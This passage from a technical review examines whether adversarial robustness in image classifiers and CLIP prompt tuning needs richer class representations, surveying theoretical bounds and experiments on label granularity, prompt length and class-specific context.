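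The remedy is to round each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding them. Rounding removes any change smaller than 1, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. On this task, the trade-off between the two exists only for linear classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier described a task that no classifier, linear or not, can solve both accurately and robustly.

Rounding is a small addition to a classifier, but Nakkiran's other construction shows that robustness can also require an enormous one. The input consists of $n$ random bits $z$ and one extra number, $\varepsilon\, g(z)$, where $g$ is a yes-or-no function that no algorithm can predict noticeably better than guessing without exponential running time. The label is $g(z)$. A classifier can reach 100% clean accuracy by looking at the extra number alone. An attacker with limit $\varepsilon$ can erase that number, and the classifier must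 then compute $g$ from the bits. A robust classifier exists, since rounding recovers the bits, but it needs exponential time.

Nakkiran concedes that nature is unlikely to produce such a function. He suggests a more realistic version in which $g$ is merely too hard for neural networks of a given size. The general pattern of an easy but fragile clue alongside a hard but reliable one seems more plausible for images than the function itself. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) adds a theorem that networks tend to learn the simple features during training and neglect the complex robust ones when perturbed data are harder to fit.

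### How large a robust network must be

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, obtained an exponential gap without assuming a hard function. They count the parameters of ReLU networks, which alternate linear layers with a step that sets negative values to zero. A network needs only about $Nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, to classify $N$ training examples of dimension $d$ robustly if the distance between the classes is more than four times the attack limit. To classify new examples robustly, the number of parameters it needs can grow exponentially with $d$, even when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

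The proof uses a grid of points on a flat sheet at height 1/2 in a $d$-dimensional cube, with $K$ positions along each of the sheet's $d-1$ directions. Each of the $K^{d-1}$ grid points gets one example, and a coin toss decides whether it belongs to the first class and sits just above the sheet or belongs to the second and sits just below. A flat boundary therefore labels every unperturbed example correctly. But an attacker can press every example onto the sheet, leaving only its grid position to identify its class, so a robust classifier must have memorised most of the coin tosses. There are a billion of them when $K=10$ and $d=10$. The number of arbitrary labels that a ReLU network can memorise grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so the network has to be exponentially large in $d$.

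Height has the same role here as the fragile number in Nakkiran's construction, and the coin tosses replace his hard function. Since $d$ is many thousands for a photograph, applying the result literally to pixels would rule out robust classification altogether. Li, Jin and colleagues therefore also consider data lying on a curved surface, or manifold, with a much smaller dimension $k$. The sufficient size is then exponential in roughly $k$ instead of $d$, but some tasks still require a size exponential in $k$.

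All these lower bounds describe worst cases, so they may not apply to photographs. The paper itself proves that classifying two classes that are separated by a gap can require an exponentially large network, even without an attack. Networks of ordinary size do classify photographs accurately, so photographs must have more structure than a gap between classes. They may also have enough structure for robust classification without a much larger network, and nothing suggests that the labels of images near a boundary are random.

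Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, explain why adversarial training often produces networks that are robust on training data but not on test data. Starting from an accurate but fragile network, they place a small ball around each training example and make the network give that example's label everywhere inside the ball. For $N$ examples of dimension $D$, this takes only about $ND$ extra parameters, and the network remains fragile outside the training set. Real networks show a similar gap. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a CIFAR-10 network with 96% accuracy on attacked training images and 47% on attacked test images. Extra capacity in a prompt could likewise go into memorising the surroundings of 16 training images per class.

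How much more complex a robust classifier must be also depends on the size of the attack, as on the circle. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) measure an attack by $\rho$, the ratio of its radius to half the smallest distance between training examples of different classes. At $\rho=1$ the balls around the closest two such examples touch, and no continuous function can fit both balls. With distances measured as angles, the attack on the circle has $\rho=0.9$, and one vector per class is enough up to $\rho=0.75$.

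When the ratio $\rho$ is small enough, memorising $N$ examples robustly takes about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, no more than memorising them without robustness. The proof covers only ratios below $1/(5N\sqrt{d})$, which is about 3 in 10 million for 1,600 images of 224 by 224 pixels. The bounds rise for larger ratios. On some datasets, the first hidden layer must have at least $\rho^2\min(N-1,d)$ neurons, or 400 for those 1,600 images at $\rho=0.5$. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) shows that narrow networks are enough when the ratio is small, and gives nearly tight bounds on the radius within which a network of a given width can memorise robustly.

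### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a bound that does not depend on a specially constructed task. They measure robustness by a function's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. A small constant means a smooth function, whose output no small perturbation can change much. For $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ and a model with $p$ parameters, any function that fits noisy training labels more closely than the noise allows has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

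$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting $n$ labels takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a function whose Lipschitz constant stays bounded takes about $nd$.

The proof starts with a function with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before the data are drawn. Under the paper's main assumption, isoperimetry, a smooth function in many dimensions takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so its chance of fitting $n$ random labels is about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$. A model with $p$ parameters of moderate size can represent roughly $\exp(p)$ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to fit the data, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the bound.

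Bubeck and Sellke compared this with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow, so Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives a prediction of 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robust networks of 2021 had. They call these calculations highly speculative, and the wide range for the effective dimension makes agreement on MNIST easier to achieve.

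*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for data distributions other than those the law assumes, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough. The law also requires noisy labels, since without noise a small model might be able to represent a smooth function that is correct. The law relates smoothness to training error, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new images. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between these quantities a "fantastic open problem".

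More, Das and colleagues (2026) take up that problem in *Does Order Matter*. They prove that a sufficiently smooth function that fits its training labels below the noise level must do worse on attacked test data than on attacked training data. From this they derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that holds for any data distribution and grows as $n^{1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the input dimension. For functions with small training error, a finer version of the bound also depends on the size of the attack. With MNIST's 60,000 images and 784 pixels, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.01, so the bound hardly grows with the number of images. The bound does not include the number of parameters, so the result links smoothness to robust generalisation without showing that robust generalisation takes a larger model.

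### From the whole classifier to the class representation

These theorems imply that CLIP needs richer class representations for robustness only under three assumptions. The robust map from pixels to labels must be more complex than the accurate one for real photographs, the extra complexity must belong in the class representations, and richer prompts must be able to supply it.

The assumption about photographs has some support. The theorems prove only that such tasks exist, but Bubeck and Sellke point to several experimental studies in which larger networks improved robustness more than they usually improve clean accuracy. Those studies enlarged whole networks, so they don't show which part needs the added complexity.

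In Nakkiran's constructions, it can all go into the encoder. Let the encoder round each coordinate, and one vector per class is enough: a vector of all +1s for one class and of all −1s for the other. With the hard function, the encoder can compute $g(z)$ and output one direction for "yes" and another for "no". The same trick works for any robust classifier $h$, however complex. Write $e_k$ for the vector with a 1 in position $k$ and 0 elsewhere, and set

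$$f(x)=e_{h(x)}, \qquad w_k=e_k$$

CLIP's rule then gives every image $x$ the label $h(x)$, using one vector per class. So a theorem about the complexity of the whole map from pixels to labels cannot by itself show that a class needs more than one vector. The width bound of Kim and colleagues applies to the first hidden layer, which is the part of the network farthest from the class vectors.

The class representations could do the rounding instead, but the obvious way to do this takes impractically many vectors. With 101 coordinates, one class could store every pattern of +1s and −1s in which +1 is more common, and the other class could store the rest. The stored pattern that best matches a perturbed input is the rounded input, so the best-match rule recovers the right label. Each class would need $2^{100}$ vectors, or about $10^{30}$.

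Freezing the encoder rules out the cheap solution, and so a weaker version of the argument survives. Let $F_k$ be the set of all features that an attacker can produce from images of class $k$:

$$F_k=\{\,f(x+\delta) : x \text{ in class } k,\; \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

A perfectly robust classifier must separate these sets, while clean accuracy depends only on the subset of features with $\delta=0$. If flat boundaries can separate the sets, one vector per class is enough. If the sets are disjoint but only curved boundaries can separate them, as on the circle, the classifier needs a richer decision rule. If the sets overlap, no class representation can label every attacked image correctly, because identical features get the same label.

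Which case applies depends on the encoder and the attack limit. The standard CLIP encoder appears to have heavy overlap, since neither tuned prompts nor a new linear layer made it robust. Encoders with TeCoA training are less fragile, but we can't tell from their robust accuracy alone whether the remaining errors come from overlap or from flat boundaries in the wrong place.

Robustness depends heavily on the encoder. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) proves that the robustness of a linear classifier is bounded by the robustness of the features it is built on. Intuitively, if a feature lies at distance $m$ from the nearest boundary and the encoder moves features at most $L$ times as far as the attacker moves the image, no perturbation shorter than $m/L$ can change the label. A better class representation can increase $m$ but cannot reduce $L$,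 which depends only on the encoder.

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, use a bound of this kind to guarantee that no attack within a given radius succeeds. Their classifier represents each class by an ellipsoid, whose centre and shape express more than a single vector, and the boundaries between classes can curve. On CIFAR-10, it labels 90.1% of unperturbed images correctly and guarantees correct labels for 78.2% at a radius of 0.5, measured as straight-line distance in pixel space. The best earlier method in their comparison guarantees 60.2%. The richer class representations may explain some of this gain, but the earlier methods also use different networks. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned their encoder, a robust version of CLIP from Schlarmann and colleagues, to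 make the features more regular, so part of the gain may come from features that suit a simple description of each class.

Even if flat boundaries are sufficient, robustness may make the right ones harder to learn. Yin and colleagues show this for linear classifiers, which include CLIP with a frozen encoder. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels, and thus how far its accuracy on training examples may overstate its accuracy on new ones. Attacks never lower this complexity, and under attack it can grow with the dimension of the input. Earlier work by Cullina and colleagues found that, for linear classifiers, attacks do not increase the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Neither result implies that a robust linear classifier needs more numbers per class. The increase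 in Rademacher complexity fits better with Nakkiran's hypothesis that robust learning takes more examples.

Whether richer prompts can supply the missing complexity depends on how they are richer. The circle example and the theorems about clusters support storing several vectors per class, as long as the classifier uses the best match or weights that depend on the image. They don't support longer prompts or class-specific contexts, which leave the boundaries flat. If a longer or class-specific prompt makes a classifier more robust while the encoder stays frozen, it must have moved the flat boundaries to better places, which a shorter or shared prompt either could not reach or failed to find in training.

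## The case that robustness favours simpler labels and fewer features

The opposite view rests mainly on an experiment in which networks became less robust as they learned to tell more classes apart, and on a mathematical example in which a robust classifier must ignore nearly all the features that an accurate one uses.

### Training with two to ten labels

For *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them all on telling one class from the other nine. Only the training labels differed. If the chosen class was "dog", the simplest network learned the labels "dog" and "other". The next learned "dog", "cat" and "other", and the last learned all ten classes. Some classes are harder to recognise than others, so they ran the experiment with 20 random orderings of the classes.

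A ten-class network can make mistakes that a two-class network cannot, such as calling a cat an airplane. To keep the comparison fair, Qian and colleagues counted only attacks that moved an image into or out of the chosen class. If that class was dog, an attack on a dog image succeeded when the network gave any other label, but an attack on a cat image succeeded only when the network called it a dog.

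Robust accuracy fell as the number of labels rose. Cutting the labels from ten to six helped little, but cutting them to four or two helped significantly. Clean accuracy, measured on separate networks trained on unperturbed images, rose slightly with the number of labels. If label detail counts as richness, these results are the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, whatever scale is used for accuracy.

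The strength of the attack is unclear because the plot contrasting the two trends uses perturbations of length 1, but the appendix gives a limit of 0.5 for both training and testing. If the networks were tested on perturbations twice as long as those in training, part of the effect may come from how they handle unfamiliar attacks.

The result also cannot show that robustness requires few class vectors. A ten-class network can copy any two-class network by using one vector for "dog" and a second vector for all nine other classes, so adding labels cannot lower the best achievable robust accuracy ($R^*(10)\ge R^*(2)$). The drop in robust accuracy must come from training, which also pushes the ten-class network to separate cats from airplanes under attack, a distinction the test does not measure.

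Ordinary training involves the same extra work, yet there the added labels helped slightly. Adversarial training may leave a network less spare capacity for that work. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) found a similar pattern without attacks, on images of clothing in two broad classes with four subclasses each. Training on the subclasses gave higher accuracy than training on the broad classes in networks with more parameters, but lower accuracy in networks with fewer. Qian and colleagues used only a ResNet-18 in their label experiment, so they could not tell whether a larger network would lose less robustness.

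### Ten two-way classifiers in place of one

Qian and colleagues used their finding to build a defence. They adversarially trained ten separate networks, each to tell one class from the rest, and gave every image the class whose network produced the highest score. With ResNet-18 networks and a limit of 8/255, clean accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 76.6% for a single ten-class network. Robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 44.4%, compared with 43.2%. With smaller networks, robust accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.6% but clean accuracy fell from 63.3% to 58.5%.

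Ten networks have about ten times as many parameters as one, so the combined classifier is hardly simpler. According to the paper, though, size alone adds little robustness, and a single ResNet-50 reached only 43.9%. But two other ways of dividing the task into simpler ones failed. A classifier that first separated animals from objects and then chose a class was less robust than the single network, and one built from pairwise comparisons lost a lot of clean accuracy.

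To fool the ten networks together, an attacker usually has to lower the correct network's score while raising another's. To test whether one perturbation could do both, Qian and colleagues compared the networks' loss gradients. For each image, they took the highest cosine similarity between the correct network's gradient and any other network's. It averaged about 0.2 for ResNet-18, so the gradients were far from aligned. They conclude that few perturbations can fool several networks at once. However, misaligned gradients could also just make such perturbations harder for PGD to find, which would be a form of gradient masking.

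The choice of attack affected accuracy much more than the choice of defence. At 8/255, the combined classifier's accuracy ranged from 44.8% under the strongest of six ten-step attacks to 54.4% under the weakest. The lower figure is about one point above the single network's 43.7%, and a slightly better attack could erase that advantage.

### Experiments in which finer labels helped

Li, Pan and colleagues got the opposite result. They repeated their CIFAR-10 comparison, described earlier, on MNIST, testing whether networks could tell odd digits from even ones. Finer labels again made the networks more robust.

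In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues trained two ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. They trained one on the 100 classes and added up its scores within each group, and trained the other directly on the 20 groups. The network trained on the 100 classes made fewer errors under attack at every perturbation limit they tried.

The most obvious difference is that both of these experiments used ordinary training, whereas the falling curve of Qian and colleagues came from adversarial training. Ordinary training on two classes puts little pressure on a network to learn what distinguishes the subclasses. Finer labels add that pressure, but adversarial training may already provide it. In a two-dimensional example, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues found that finer labels gave a network a more intricate boundary and wider margins, and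 that adversarial training on the two original labels made the boundary even more intricate and the margins even wider. Finer labels might therefore help a network under ordinary training but hinder it under adversarial training.

The tasks also differed, in that Qian and colleagues subdivided only the "other" class, while the other two experiments subdivided every class. None of the three varied the labels and the type of training together, so the explanation remains a guess.

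### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The mathematical example comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one reliable feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\ldots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

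With $p=0.95$, $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta=0.03$, each weak feature is almost pure noise. But their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable feature alone.

An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta=0.06$ can shift the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average of the weak features then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time. The reliable feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

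No classifier can avoid this trade-off, because the attacked weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. Suppose the reliable feature suggests −1 and the weak ones suggest +1. Without an attack, this happens when the label is +1 and the reliable feature is wrong, which is the case for 5% of examples with that label. Under attack, it happens when the label is −1 and the reliable feature is right, which is the case for 95%. A classifier that trusts the weak features gains accuracy in the first situation and loses 19 times as much in the second. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ limits robust accuracy to

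$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

At 99% clean accuracy the limit is 19%, and at 96% it is 76%.

Adversarial training resolves the conflict by dropping the weak features. In a linear classifier, a weight $w_i$ on a weak feature adds $\eta|w_i|$ to the correct label's score on average, but an attacker can subtract $2\eta|w_i|$. Under attack, every such weight therefore lowers the score on average, so the best robust classifier sets them all to zero and has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

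Adding the 10,000 weak features raises the best possible clean accuracy from 95% to more than 99%, but leaves the best possible robust accuracy at 95%. If richness means the number of features a classifier uses, then the best clean accuracy requires a richer representation here than the best robust accuracy does, which is the opposite of the hypothesis.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. They then trained an ordinary classifier on only the most strongly correlated pixels. When they used few enough pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

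### The opposite moral from similar tasks

Whether robustness favours fewer features depends on whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Such a classifier exists in Nakkiran's similar task, and it uses all the weak coordinates after rounding them. Rounding cannot help in Tsipras and colleagues' example, because the attack cannot be detected from the weak features.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues make this objection and give an example where robustness needs a more intricate boundary. Small discs of data lie around points on a grid, and the label depends on whether the point's coordinates add up to an even or odd number. If the points form a staircase, (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,2) and so on, a diagonal line separates the classes, but its distance from the nearest points is at most about 0.35. A rule that rounds to the nearest grid point and then checks the sum has a boundary 0.5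 from the nearest points. This rule looks more complicated when drawn, but its VC dimension is no higher than that of a straight line. The theorem guarantees only that the straight line fails under attack on at least 0.05% of examples.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues think a robust classifier for photographs probably exists, because people seem to be robust classifiers and because Yang and colleagues found that the classes in image datasets are well separated even as raw pixels. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below neural networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get part of their clean accuracy from such features, and they would then lose that part in adversarial training.

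*How benign is benign overfitting?* also gives evidence that robust networks learn less about unusual images. In one experiment, 15% of MNIST's training images were given random labels. An ordinary network learned every training label, while an adversarially trained one failed to learn 997, of which 994 were random. Not learning wrong labels is useful, because a network that fits a mislabelled image becomes vulnerable to adversarial examples near it. But the adversarially trained network also failed to fit some correctly labelled images of rare kinds, and it then misclassified similar images in the test set. Representing a rare kind of cat may therefore help clean accuracy more than robust accuracy.

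### Image features with fewer dimensions

If robust classifiers use fewer features, forcing a network to use fewer might make it robust. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) tried this without adversarial training in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*. Their method adds a matrix of limited rank, used only during training, and penalises the network when the matrix cannot reproduce the network's image features. This pushes the features of all images towards a subspace with few dimensions. For a ResNet-50, which represents each image with 2,048 numbers, they set the limit at 100 dimensions.

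On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed at 95.4%, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose greatly. The table also includes a transferred attack, which creates perturbations on the undefended network and applies them to the low-rank one.

| Attack limit | Undefended, direct attack | Low-rank, direct attack | Low-rank, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| 10/255 | 21.8% | 78.1% | 47.5% |
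| 16/255 | 7.8% | 77.0% | 28.0% |
| 20/255 | 4.5% | 76.6% | 20.6% |

The direct attack appears to have been failing. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should do at least as much damage as one who attacks a different network and hopes the result transfers, but here the transferred attack did far more. The direct attack also barely improved when its limit rose from 8/255 to 20/255. Even the undefended network kept 31.0% accuracy at 8/255, whereas an ordinary CIFAR-10 network tested by Tsipras and colleagues kept 0.00% at that limit.

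A knowledgeable attacker could reuse the transferred images, so robust accuracy was at most 56.8% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 20/255. The paper came out two years before AutoAttack, and a stronger attack might lower these figures further. With a ResNet-18, the same penalty raised accuracy under direct attack at 8/255 only from 26.7% to 31.3%.

It is also unclear whether fewer dimensions caused the gains. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues also built a network with a permanent layer of the same limited rank, and it was about as easy to fool as the undefended one. They attribute this to the layer blocking useful signals early in training. Also, the undefended network's features already varied mostly in about ten directions, so the penalty had few dimensions left to remove.

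### Labels made of sound

Some researchers have argued for richer labels instead. A standard label for one of ten classes is a list of nine zeros and a one. In *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) replaced this list with a spectrogram, a picture of the sound of the class name spoken aloud. For CIFAR images, each spectrogram had 64 by 64 values. The network learned to output the spectrogram, and its prediction was the class whose stored spectrogram was closest to the output.

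Networks trained with speech labels had about the same clean accuracy as those trained with standard labels. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, it was 92.7% with speech labels and 93.2% with standard labels. Under attack, the networks trained with speech labels were consistently more accurate on both CIFAR datasets and with all three network designs.

The controls show that the meaning of the labels had little effect on robustness. Spectrograms cut into slices and shuffled worked as well as intact ones, and so did matrices of random numbers. Matrices filled with a single repeated value did worse than the other large labels. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that labels should have many dimensions and high entropy, meaning that their values vary a lot. But short lists of random numbers made networks about as robust as large random matrices did, so the number of dimensions does not seem to matter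 for robustness.

The attacks were weak, as one took a single step and the other took five. None of the networks had adversarial training. The main attack on a speech network pushed its output away from the correct spectrogram, which does not necessarily bring it closer to a wrong one. A targeted version aimed at a wrong class, but chose that class at random instead of taking the nearest.

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) trained networks on labels that record the share of people who chose each class for an image. These labels improved accuracy under a single-step attack, but under PGD, a multi-step attack, accuracy was 1% with the human labels and 0% with standard ones.

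### From labels to class vectors

In CLIP, a prompt can become richer while the list of classes stays the same. The label experiments changed the list, which also changed what the network had to learn. A ten-class network uses its extra vectors to separate classes such as cats and airplanes, whereas a class-specific prompt only lets the representation of "cat" vary more freely. A drop in robustness with more labels therefore doesn't predict that richer prompts would reduce robustness.

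The experiments that favour finer labels don't provide much evidence about the number of vectors either. Li, Pan and colleagues and Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues both added up the subclass scores at test time. In a ResNet, this is equivalent to using one vector per broad class, for the same reason that averaging CLIP's text features is. These networks were more robust even though their boundaries in feature space were flat, so the benefit must have come from better image features or a better direction for that vector. The image features can't improve if the encoder is frozen.

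The example of one reliable feature leaves open how freely training must be able to adjust a class vector. The robust classifier in that example is a simple vector with only one non-zero entry, but to find it, training must be able to set each of the other 10,000 entries to zero. A linear classifier can do this directly, whereas a prompt can change CLIP's text features only through the text encoder. Reaching a simpler vector might therefore take a longer or class-specific prompt.

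Li, Pan and colleagues ran one experiment on frozen CLIP features, training a small two-layer network on ViT-B/32 features of CIFAR-10 images. They found that these features form roughly one cluster per class. When the network was trained with two labels, its weight vectors mixed the clusters that shared a label, whereas with ten labels each weight vector lined up with a single cluster. Finer labels can thus produce separate weight vectors even when the image features are fixed, but the experiment compared only the weights and did not attack the two classifiers.

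## Evidence from longer prompts and class-specific prompts

Li and colleagues attacked classifiers that differ only in their class representations. They tuned prompts of different lengths, with either shared (unified) or class-specific context, on the same frozen image encoder. Each class still has a single text feature, so a richer prompt can improve accuracy only by moving the flat boundaries between classes.

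### Prompt length

Li and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length by varying the number of learned vectors, with 16 images per class and an attack limit of 4/255. The table shows averages over the 11 datasets.

| Context and measure | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 8 vectors | 16 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, clean accuracy | 43.63% | 48.09% | 50.19% | 51.06% |
| Shared, robust accuracy | 16.75% | 18.59% | 19.65% | 20.19% |
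| Class-specific, clean accuracy | 53.77% | 54.07% | 54.21% | 54.21% |
| Class-specific, robust accuracy | 20.77% | 20.53% | 20.52% | 20.68% |

Lengthening the shared prompt from 1 vector to 16 raised clean accuracy by 7.4 points and robust accuracy by 3.4. Clean accuracy also gained more in log-odds (0.30 against 0.23) and in the share of errors removed (13% against 4%). Robust accuracy gained more only relative to its starting value (21% against 17%), and the retention ratio barely moved, from 38.4% to 39.5%. Robustness therefore doesn't seem to need the extra length more than clean accuracy does.

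A single learned vector does much better than the hand-written prompts, which reach 33.0% clean and 10.3% robust accuracy on the same encoder. It raises both accuracies more than adding another 15 vectors does. Most of the hand-written prompts put at least four words around the class name, so the learned prompt is shorter than most of them. The improvement comes from tuning on the dataset's own images.

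Length made almost no difference when the context was class-specific. Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of parameters. Even with one vector per class, a class-specific context has more parameters than a shared context of 16 vectors if the dataset has more than 16 classes, as all but EuroSAT do.

A related explanation is that one class-specific vector has 512 learned values, as many as the text feature it controls. If the text encoder lets those values move the text feature in nearly every direction, further vectors add little. A shared vector has to position the text features of all classes at once, so adding more vectors can help more. The accuracies are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

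Differences of a few tenths of a point in the table probably mean nothing. When Li and colleagues moved the class name from the end of the shared prompt to the front or middle, clean accuracy changed by up to 0.9 points and robust accuracy by up to 0.2.

Later experiments suggest that longer prompts add little robustness. *MoAPT* (2025) found no obvious gain in robustness from lengthening a single prompt to 32 or 64 vectors. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 2, 4, 6 and 8 vectors on the texture dataset DTD, with 16 images per class and a perturbation limit of 1/255. Clean accuracy ranged from 62.9% to 65.7% and robust accuracy from 57.5% to 60.2%, and both were highest with six vectors.

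Liu and colleagues' method also adapts the prompts to each image and pools predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of the image. When they used an attack that accounts for this randomness, robust accuracy on DTD was only 19.3%. The comparison of prompt lengths therefore probably measured resistance to an attack that was too weak.

*TAME* (2026) tunes prompts at test time. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49.9% with two prompt vectors to 53.4% with four, then fell to 45.0% with 32. Test-time tuning usually fits a prompt to very little data, so longer prompts may do badly in this setting for reasons unrelated to robustness.

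### Shared and class-specific context

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of context at four amounts of training data, always with 16 learned vectors. "All" means the full training set (100 images per class on ImageNet). The retention ratios are computed from the published averages.

| Limit | Images per class | Shared: clean | Robust | Retention | Class-specific: clean | Robust | Retention |
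|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 51.3% | 35.1% | 68% | 39.9% | 26.2% | 66% |
| 1/255 | 4 | 58.2% | 40.8% | 70% | 54.3% | 37.8% | 70% |
| 1/255 | 16 | 66.5% | 49.0% | 74% | 66.6% | 49.1% | 74% |
| 1/255 | all | 70.9% | 54.3% | 77% | 73.5% | 57.1% | 78% |
| 4/255 | 1 | 33.1% | 11.4% | 34% | 28.1% | 8.1% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 4 | 41.8% | 15.2% | 36% | 41.9% | 14.4% | 34% |
| 4/255 | 16 | 51.1% | 20.2% | 40% | 54.2% | 20.7% | 38% |
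| 4/255 | all | 54.9% | 24.8% | 45% | 59.4% | 27.0% | 46% |

With one image per class, class-specific context does worse on both measures at both limits, and falls below the hand-written prompts. It does better on both measures when trained on all the data. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to overfitting. On a dataset with 100 classes, one-shot training has to learn 819,200 values from 100 images.

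At 4/255, the advantage of class-specific context appears first in clean accuracy. If robustness needed such context more than clean accuracy does, the advantage should appear first in robust accuracy instead. With four images per class, the two kinds of context have almost the same clean accuracy, but class-specific context has 0.8 points less robust accuracy. With 16 images, it is 3.1 points ahead on clean accuracy and only 0.5 points ahead on robust accuracy. The four-shot gap is small, but the result doesn't depend on the scale used to compare clean and robust accuracy, because clean accuracy is practically equal. At 1/255, the two kinds of context are level on both measures at 16 images per class.

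With all the training data and a perturbation limit of 1/255, class-specific context adds 2.6 points of clean accuracy and 2.8 points of robust accuracy. At a limit of 4/255, it adds 4.5 points of clean accuracy and 2.3 points of robust accuracy. In log-odds, the clean gain is slightly larger at both limits (0.13 against 0.11 at 1/255, and 0.18 against 0.12 at 4/255). The claim that richer class representations help both accuracies fits these results better than the claim that they help robust accuracy more.

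The averages hide differences between datasets that the amount of data doesn't explain. Class-specific context did better than shared context on Flowers102 at all four amounts of data, and worse on ImageNet at all four. ImageNet has the most training images but also the most classes, and TeCoA had already fitted the image encoder to one hand-written prompt per ImageNet class.

The benefit of class-specific context also depends on the encoder. With the usual encoder, class-specific and shared context performed about the same in the 16-shot comparison at 1/255. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, class-specific context reached 60.2% clean and 39.3% robust accuracy, against 58.4% and 38.3% for shared context. The gain was again larger for clean accuracy.

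### Retention rises with the amount of data

As the training data grows, retention at 4/255 rises from 34% to 45% with shared context and from 29% to 46% with class-specific context. With the same amount of data, retention differs between the two kinds of context by at most six percentage points, and by at most two with four or more images per class. Retention therefore varies more with the amount of data than with the richness of the prompt.

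More training data raises clean and robust accuracy by nearly the same amount in log-odds. At 4/255, going from one image per class to all of them raises the log-odds of clean accuracy by 0.90 and of robust accuracy by 0.94 with shared context, and by 1.32 and 1.43 with class-specific context. Because robust accuracy starts lower, these shifts are enough to produce most of the rise in retention, so the rise does not show that data helps robustness in particular. Part of the rise may also reflect a changing mix of datasets, since tuning helps some, such as Flowers102 and EuroSAT, far more than others.

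Outside ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained for 50 passes over the data with one image per class and for 200 passes with 16, so the 16-shot prompts were trained on 64 times as many examples, counting repeats. Some of the apparent effect of more data could therefore come from longer training.

Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, found a much larger effect of data when the image encoder could change as well. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

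$$W = W_0 + BA$$

With rank 2, $B$ has two columns and $A$ has two rows, so a 512 by 512 matrix needs 2,048 learned values instead of 262,144. Ghiasvand and colleagues added such corrections to both encoders and trained them on attacked images. The table shows their average results over eight datasets for the version that updates the perturbation six times per training step. The test attack was 20-step PGD with a limit of two brightness levels.

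| Images per class | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 20.1% | 32% |
| 4 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 75% |
| 16 | 83.8% | 67.0% | 80% |

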